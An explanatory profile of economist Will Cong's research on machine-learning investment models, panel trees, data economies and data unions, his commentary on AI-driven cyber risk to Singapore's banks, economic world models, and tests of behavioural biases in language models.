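Excluding companies without credit ratings is a harder test, lowering the Sharpe ratio from 2.00 to 1.04 and alpha to between 2.4% and 5.3%. The team calls these figures lower bounds because it set holdings of unrated companies to zero without retraining the model. That defence is fair for alpha, which shrinks automatically when less money is invested, but weaker for the Sharpe ratio, which does not depend on the amount invested. Retraining on rated companies alone would show how much of the performance can be recovered.

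#### Returns that fade

Many patterns in stock returns have weakened since the early 2000s, partly because investors learned about them and traded on them. AlphaPortfolio's Sharpe ratio peaked at 4.7 in the early test years but was still 1.97 from 2001 to 2016. Cong and his coauthors see no downward trend after 2000.

The early results also benefit from hindsight. The 51 characteristics resemble ones researchers had already linked to stock returns, and some of those links became known only during the test period. For example, the change in inventories, which turned out to be the most important characteristic, was first shown to predict returns in 2002. The transformer dates from 2017, so no investor in the test period could have used this model, and its results are weak evidence of what it would earn against rivals with similar tools.

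The best remedy would be to test the model on data from the years since the first draft in 2019, because those data could not have influenced its design. In Cong's 2026 slides, the sample still ends in June 2016.

### What drives the choices

A fund manager may not want to trust a model that nobody can explain, so the team approximated AlphaPortfolio with a much simpler formula, which adds up the most influential characteristics and their squares. They call this "economic distillation". Inventory changes were among the three most important terms in 82% of months. Recent returns also mattered, and stocks that had just risen tended to get lower scores.

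The simpler formula had a Sharpe ratio of only 1.02 across all stocks. Without the smallest companies, it reached 2.04, close to the full model's 2.21, so the full model seems to behave much like a simple one for larger companies. But the formula can't replace the model, because the formula's weights come from the model's scores and change every month.

### Panel trees

Cong's other main approach is designed to be easy to interpret. In *Growing the Efficient Frontier on Panel Trees*, Cong, Feng and colleagues (2025) sort stocks into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions. A panel tree, or P-Tree, chooses each question so that the resulting groups serve an investment goal, usually the highest possible Sharpe ratio.

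The team used monthly data on US stocks from 1981 to 2020, with 61 characteristics for each stock. All stocks start in one group. The computer tests four split points on each characteristic, or 244 possible splits. For each split, it forms two portfolios, finds the best combination of them and calculates that combination's Sharpe ratio.

The winning question was whether a company's latest earnings surprise was in the bottom 40%. Stocks with poor surprises had a Sharpe ratio of 0.25, and the others had 0.64. Together they can do better than either. For two portfolios with Sharpe ratios s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of ρ, the best achievable ratio is

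√[(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

If the correlation is 0.9, this comes to 0.98. The investor reaches that figure by buying the better group and shorting the worse one, which cancels much of the risk the two groups share.

The next two questions were both about trading volume. Among companies with good earnings surprises, the least traded fifth of stocks did better than the rest, while among those with poor surprises, the least traded did worse. Buying the first little-traded group and shorting the second earned more than 2% a month. A conventional ranking by trading volume alone would miss this, because the two effects partly cancel out.

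Ordinary decision trees score a split using only the stocks in the group being split, so they start to fit noise as the groups get smaller. A panel tree scores every split by its effect on the best portfolio that can be built from all the groups, so each split uses data from the whole market. The main version stops after nine splits, which produce ten groups, and takes about 20 minutes to train on a server.

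#### How good are the results?

One tree reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.37 over the 40 years, and a combination of 20 trees reached 15.63. These numbers are far too high to expect in practice, because the team built and measured the portfolios on the same data. They also trained trees on 1981 to 2000 and tested them on 2001 to 2020, and then did the reverse. On the test data, the Sharpe ratios were above 3, which is very high but much lower than in training. Cong and his colleagues say this gap is why one should focus on the out-of-sample results.

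The objection about hard-to-trade stocks applies here too. The group with the highest return, 2.46% a month, consisted of cheap, profitable companies with good earnings surprises and very low trading volume. It typically contained 112 stocks, and a large fund would struggle to buy many of these shares without pushing up the price.

Anyone can read the tree and see why a stock is in a particular group, which is impossible with AlphaPortfolio. In simulations where the team knew which characteristics drove returns, the first few splits usually used those characteristics, provided the data included them. But the tree's shape changes when the team trains it on a different period, so one tree's set of questions is not a general rule about the market. To see which characteristics matter more generally, the team grew many trees on random samples of the data. Earnings surprises, trading volume and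 the ratio of book value to market value within an industry appeared repeatedly.

### Combining theory with data

Cong says in his slides that chance patterns "can look profitable in-sample but decay out-of-sample". For example, one of his own strategies uses trees to find stocks whose returns are easier to predict. Its Sharpe ratio fell from 2.33 in the training years, 1973 to 2002, to 0.75 from 2003 to 2022.

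His recent work with Cao, Chen and other coauthors tries to limit such decay by building economic theory into a neural network. During training, the network minimises

λ₁ × (error on the data) + λ₂ × (distance from the theory)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. The theory might be the Black–Scholes formula for option prices, in which case the computer estimates the formula's unknown volatility at the same time. A network trained this way has to fit the past without straying too far from a relationship that economists have other reasons to believe.

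Cong reports that in tests on data from 1996 to 2022, the method's errors in pricing S&P 500 options were about 10% to 15% lower than those of leading neural networks. Ordinary networks were competitive when the test period was close to the training period. The method's advantage was greatest in volatile markets, where past patterns are most likely to break down. But the method needs a reasonable theory to start from, and economists have a much better one for option prices than for stock returns.

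### Growth in a data economy

Cong's investing papers use existing data, but he has also studied where data come from and who benefits from them. With Danxia Xie and Longtian Zhang, he modelled a data economy, in which data produced by consumers are an input to production and innovation, in *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (*Management Science*, 2021).

In their model, consumers can sell their data to firms that innovate. They earn money from it but risk a loss of privacy, and they weigh one against the other when deciding how much to sell. The firms combine the data with the work of researchers to produce new knowledge. Growth economists usually write such a relationship in a form like

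new knowledge = η · N^ζ · D^ξ · L^(1−ξ)

where N is existing knowledge, D is data, L is the labour of researchers, η is a measure of efficiency, and ζ and ξ lie between 0 and 1. If ξ is ½, four times as much data doubles the output of the same researchers. A firm can therefore make up for a shortage of researchers by using more data.

Cong, Xie and Zhang found that firms in a free market hire too few researchers and use too much data compared with what an ideal planner would choose. The economy can still grow at the same rate in the long run, but from a different level. They recommend subsidising innovators rather than regulating data directly, because a subsidy encourages firms to hire more researchers.

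They also predict that people will eventually share less data. As people get richer, extra income matters less to them, so they care relatively more about privacy. This should ease privacy worries in the long run, but an economy that is only starting to use data may get stuck in slow growth and need government help.

The prediction depends on how people value privacy as their incomes rise. It also requires that they can choose what data to share and get paid for it. Most internet users today receive free services rather than money, and many know little about what they give away, so firms may keep collecting more data than the model predicts.

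### Unions for people who supply data

Individual choices about data can also go wrong even when people fully understand them, because one person's data affect everyone else. In *Data Union and Regulation in a Data Economy*, Cong and Mayer (2023) studied this problem using a model of competing firms.

Suppose a million people use a service, and each person's data make it worth a thousandth of a cent more to every user. One person's data then bring users a total benefit of $10, but she gets almost none of it. If she values her privacy at $2, she will refuse to share them, although users as a group would gain if she did. Now suppose her data also help the firm push out its rivals, and the resulting higher prices cost each user two thousandths of a cent. Sharing then does $20 of damage, which outweighs the $10 benefit, but she will agree to it if the firm pays her $3.

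Users can therefore share either too little or too much. They also ignore how their choices affect firms' willingness to invest in collecting and processing data. *Antitrust Regulation and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, an earlier version of the paper, describes how the problem can reinforce itself, because data improve a service and the improvement tends to leave the market to fewer firms.

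Cong and Mayer propose a data union, which would coordinate what its members share, much as a trade union bargains for workers. In the example, the union would have members share their data in the first case and withhold it in the second. They argue that privacy rules, data sharing between firms and markets for data can't solve the whole problem. A privacy rule, for instance, may protect competition but make services worse. A data trust, which would sell people's data for them, could work as well as a union.

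The account of the problem is more convincing than the proposed solution, a union of users. A union must represent a large share of users to have influence, but each user can get the better service and stronger competition without joining. Its leaders would also have to judge when more data would harm competition, which is difficult even for regulators. And a union that controlled most users' data could itself become a monopoly, for example by selling exclusive access to the highest bidder.

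## What does he say publicly about the uses and risks of AI?

Cong uses AI in his own research, as in AlphaPortfolio, and many of his public remarks about AI are hopeful. In a March 2026 interview with Nanyang Business School, he said the world was moving towards an "agentic economy", his term for an economy in which AI systems are participants and not only tools. An AI agent might compare lenders, agree a loan and move the money without asking its owner to approve each step. Cong expects this to bring large opportunities and serious risks, though he did not specify the risks. He wants economists to help design such systems rather than leave the work to computer scientists.

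He is especially optimistic about Asia, which he thinks can leapfrog older financial systems. He points to China, which has a huge market for trying out new ideas, and Singapore, which is short of land and people and can serve as a laboratory for digital finance and the rules around it. He gave no figures, and these are reasons for optimism more than testable forecasts.

### The Mythos commentary

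Three weeks later he sounded more worried in a commentary for Singapore's *Straits Times*, *Anthropic’s Mythos is a warning shot* (2026). The American AI company Anthropic had just announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found weaknesses in major browsers and operating systems. Anthropic reportedly offered the model first to large technology and infrastructure firms so that they could repair their software, instead of releasing it widely. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an unscheduled meeting with Wall Street executives about it.

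Cong first points to a gap in the rules on AI in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, has principles for the fair and accountable use of AI in finance and a scheme that helps banks test their AI systems. Like most such rules around the world, these cover how banks use AI. They apply if a bank's model unfairly turns down borrowers, but they do little if a criminal attacks a bank with a model built outside the financial industry.

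Banks spend heavily on cybersecurity, but Cong says they have built much of it around known weaknesses and familiar kinds of attackers. An AI system that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is harder to defend against. Banks also share software, cloud services and communications networks, so one flaw can affect many of them at once. As programs take over more trading and payments, people have less time to step in. A technical flaw could then disrupt the whole financial system, with salaries arriving late and customers losing trust in their banking apps. Because Singapore handles payments for much of the region, the disruption could spread abroad.

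The last step is the least certain because banks' systems differ and firms may repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, which was the purpose of giving defenders early access to Mythos.

Cong only briefly mentions cryptography, which protects digital payments, and names quantum computers as the long-term threat to it. AI might become another threat if models can find flaws in cryptographic methods, not just in ordinary software.

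Cong warns that Anthropic has an incentive to dramatise its products. He gives more weight to the fact that officials and large banks took the risk seriously. That is weak evidence by itself, because they may have relied on what Anthropic told them. His better argument is that governments should act once the direction of a risk is clear, without waiting for proof of the worst case. Banks can't build new defences in the middle of an attack, and much of the preparation would also help in ordinary outages. How much preparation is justified depends on its cost, which he does not estimate.

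He asks MAS and its partners to simulate how a disruption would spread through the whole market. Today's exercises mainly test whether a single firm can recover from a defined attack. He also wants Singapore to host a simulation platform for the region and build its own AI capability in this area so that it does not rely entirely on foreign systems.

### What happened next

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. The government could not test the model itself and had to rely on published evaluations and partners. This supports Cong's case for national capability. The ministry said it was already developing its own AI tools for cyber defence to avoid depending on any one outside party.

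The ministry considered the threat less new than Cong did. It called Mythos part of a "continuum rather than a step change", because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable skills and open-source models would probably catch up within months. It also said that AI amplifies an existing risk to the financial system rather than creating a new kind, whereas Cong had written of "a more demanding class of threat". But if several models can do what Mythos does, it matters less whether Anthropic exaggerated, and one company's restraint offers less protection.

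MAS called together the chief executives of major financial institutions, and the Cyber Security Agency wrote to the boards of organisations that run critical infrastructure. As Oh (2026) reported in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*, the agency asked boards to check whether they knew all their critical systems and outside suppliers, and whether they could repair flaws and respond to attacks fast enough. The advice is sensible, but each organisation follows it separately. In its answer, the ministry did not mention simulating the whole financial system, which was Cong's main request. There is also no sign that his commentary prompted the response, since the agency had issued its first advisory on 15 April, six days before the commentary appeared.

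### How to rehearse a crisis

Cong calls the simulations he wants "economic world models". They show how firms, households, regulators and AI agents react to one another and to shocks, and he compares them to a flight simulator. In his slides, Cong (2026), in *AI for Finance*, writes the basic idea as

Sₜ₊₁ ~ T(Sₜ, Aₜ, i)

where Sₜ is the state of the economy at time t, Aₜ is what everyone in it does, and i is an intervention such as a new rule. T, which the computer learns from data, gives the probabilities of the possible next states.

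Suppose attackers use a flaw in shared software to shut down one bank's payment app on payday. A conventional exercise would check whether the bank can restore the app within, say, four hours. An economic world model would also simulate what customers and other banks do in the meantime.

If 20,000 worried customers each move S$5,000 to another bank, and every two who leave prompt one more to follow, another 10,000 leave, then 5,000 and so on. In total, 40,000 people withdraw S$200 million. But if every ten who leave prompt nine more, 200,000 people withdraw S$1 billion. A bank with S$500 million available can easily cover the first case. In the second, it has to borrow or delay its payments to other banks, which may then delay their own. Some companies can't pay salaries on time, and customers of healthy banks start to worry too.

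A regulator could use such a model to test whether an early public statement or an emergency loan would stop the spread. The answer depends heavily on how many others each departing customer prompts to leave, which is hard to know before a real crisis.

People also adapt, so a model that has learned from past behaviour can mislead. Cong gives an example from a study of online lending that he co-wrote. When borrowers use language models to write their loan applications, the applications become more alike and reveal less about the borrower. Lenders then choose worse borrowers, and their returns fall by 10% to 15%. Lenders can limit these losses by relying less on the text and more on hard information. A simulation that holds the lenders' behaviour fixed would miss this adjustment.

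Cong therefore looks for what he calls a "data-driven generative equilibrium", in which people's behaviour, the models that learn from it and the data it produces are consistent with one another. In the payments example, banks that expect emergency loans might keep less cash, which would make the next crisis worse.

### Would the simulations predict anything?

As with Cong's investment models, a convincing test would be out-of-sample. Researchers would give the simulation only what people knew before a past crisis, run it, and compare the result with what happened. The simulation should do better than a simple rule of thumb in several crises.

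Cong says in the commentary that NTU has already developed prototypes, but neither he nor NTU, in its announcement of the project, reports any test of them. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Cong co-wrote, suggests that the field is at an early stage. It sorts 737 papers into six levels. At the lowest, simulated people follow fixed rules. Higher up, they learn, reason with language models and acquire new skills, and then the institutions around them change too. At the top, the simulation keeps correcting itself against new data from the real economy. Han and colleagues found such systems "nearly absent", and they describe Cong's finance studies, including AlphaPortfolio, as reusable modules rather than complete systems.

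Better evidence came in November from *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built on Cong's idea but made their own model. Two of them work at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, a partner in the NTU project. Their one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of the actual levels of output, consumption and productive capital, but these levels seldom change by more than a few per cent in a normal year, so extending the recent trend would often come close too. Sudden turning points, such as the one in 2020, were harder to predict.

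When the team supplied the pandemic's effect on working hours, however, the model correctly showed output and consumption falling and debt rising relative to GDP. This is closer to what Cong needs, since a stress test estimates the effects of a given shock. But modelling household spending over years is very different from modelling a bank run over hours. Mi and colleagues also report that AI agents that tried out tax policies in the model achieved 10.29% higher simulated GDP under a shock than agents that did not. This is not evidence that the policies would work in reality.

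Crises are especially hard to learn from data because they are rare. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) points out that data constrain learned world models only in the situations the data cover, and that the models get worse when a policy change creates situations outside that range. A payment failure on an unprecedented scale would raise the same problem. Cong's insistence on economic theory may help, but only if the theory describes well how customers behave in a panic.

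### Do language models behave like people?

Many newer simulations use language models to play households and investors, which works only if the models behave like the people they represent. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked each model 16 questions that psychologists had used to study human biases, and repeated every question 100 times. Six covered preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten covered beliefs, such as judging probabilities.

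In one of them, you first receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. Then you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss for losing $1,000 or nothing. The two choices are the same, because each leaves you with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the certain amount the first time and gamble the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 trials, while Llama 3 70B chose consistently every time.

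| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like errors (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models tended to answer questions about preferences more like humans, but questions about beliefs more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, answered only two of the belief questions rationally. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find correct statistical answers. They did not test this explanation.

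They also asked models to forecast random series in which each value was ρ times the previous one plus noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next is 10. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.6 will say 30. People typically overestimate ρ, and so did the smaller models. The larger ones forecast the next value accurately but overestimated ρ when forecasting five steps ahead.

The biases were hard to correct. Telling a model to act as a rational investor raised rational answers by only about 4% on preferences and 3% on beliefs. Adding a step-by-step procedure for rational choice did not help. Giving it a summary of common human errors and telling it to avoid them cut rational answers by about 29% on the three questions where the team tried this.

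These results are useful but dated, because the models came out between 2022 and 2024. The pattern for preferences rests on only six questions, and repeating them 100 times adds little when a model gives the same answer nearly every time. Most of the questions come from well-known research that was probably in the models' training data, so some correct answers may come from memory rather than reasoning. The forecasting test avoids this problem because its data were new.

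Other research suggests the problem goes beyond textbook questions. In an investment experiment, *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* found that cues irrelevant to the payoffs changed the models' recommendations. Anyone who uses language models as agents in a simulated economy therefore has to check them against real behaviour. Han and colleagues agree that telling a model which character to play isn't enough.

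### The new institute

GIFTS, the NTU institute that Cong directs, opened on 30 May 2026. The university's business and computing colleges run it jointly. It has more than 40 outside fellows and advisers, and plans to train doctoral students, write policy papers and help new ventures. At the opening, the economist Thomas Sargent said that much of today's AI is good at finding patterns but that explaining what causes them is harder, according to NTU's *Launch of the Global Institute of Finance, Technology, and Society (GIFTS)* (2026). The same is true of economic world models, the first of the institute's two opening projects.

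The institute gives Cong a professional interest in the remedy he recommended to MAS five weeks before the launch. NTU's *Initiatives, Centres & Labs* also lists someone from HoloBit, the company where Cong is chief scientist, among the project's leaders. These ties don't count against the idea, but they are good reasons to want independent tests.

The second project, Global InferenceNet, trains and tests AI agents on economic research. Its database pairs tens of thousands of statistical tasks from published papers with the data and code behind them. NTU said at the launch that "early benchmarking" suggested language models could not yet do professional-level economic research reliably, but it gave no scores and did not name the models.

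CamoAiLab's *InferenceNet Challenge*, a public benchmark of the same name, shows what such a test involves. It has 1,000 tasks from 286 articles in 15 journals. The model receives the data and a description of the analysis, writes and runs the code, and must reproduce the published estimate and its margin of error. On what seems to be an earlier leaderboard, CamoAiLab used Codex as its strong baseline. However, it described a version that writes code in a single attempt and is no longer publicly available. Results for that system would reveal little about current agents, which can run their code, read the errors and try again.

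Other results are more favourable to the models. *EconCausal* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, compared models with three economists, who each answered ten questions per task on three tasks. The models scored higher than the economists on the first task. Commercial models roughly matched them on the second, with 68.9% against 70.0%, and did much better on the third, with 50.3% against 23.3%. Three economists are too few for firm conclusions, and answering questions is only part of research.

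Cong's team has since used language models for a good deal of research work. For the survey of 737 papers, Han and colleagues had two OpenAI models screen 7,836 candidates and classify the ones that passed, and checked borderline and low-confidence cases by hand. NTU's statement may have been fair for the models tested, but it offered little evidence, and newer models may already have made it out of date.

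### Regulation and other questions

Cong has said less about how governments should regulate AI. In his commentary, he argues that more rules and better compliance won't be enough for finance, but he does not propose limits on the companies that build AI. At the launch of GIFTS, Singapore's digital minister, Teo (2026), preferred broad principles to detailed rules in *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo* and said a person or institution must answer for every AI-driven decision. She spoke mostly about how financial firms use AI, the area that Cong thinks existing policy covers best.

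In his director's message on the NTU website, Cong hopes for AI systems "aligned with human values and welfare", but he does not explain how to build them or how to tell whether they are aligned. He takes no position in the message, the commentary or the interview on whether AI will destroy jobs or could escape human control.
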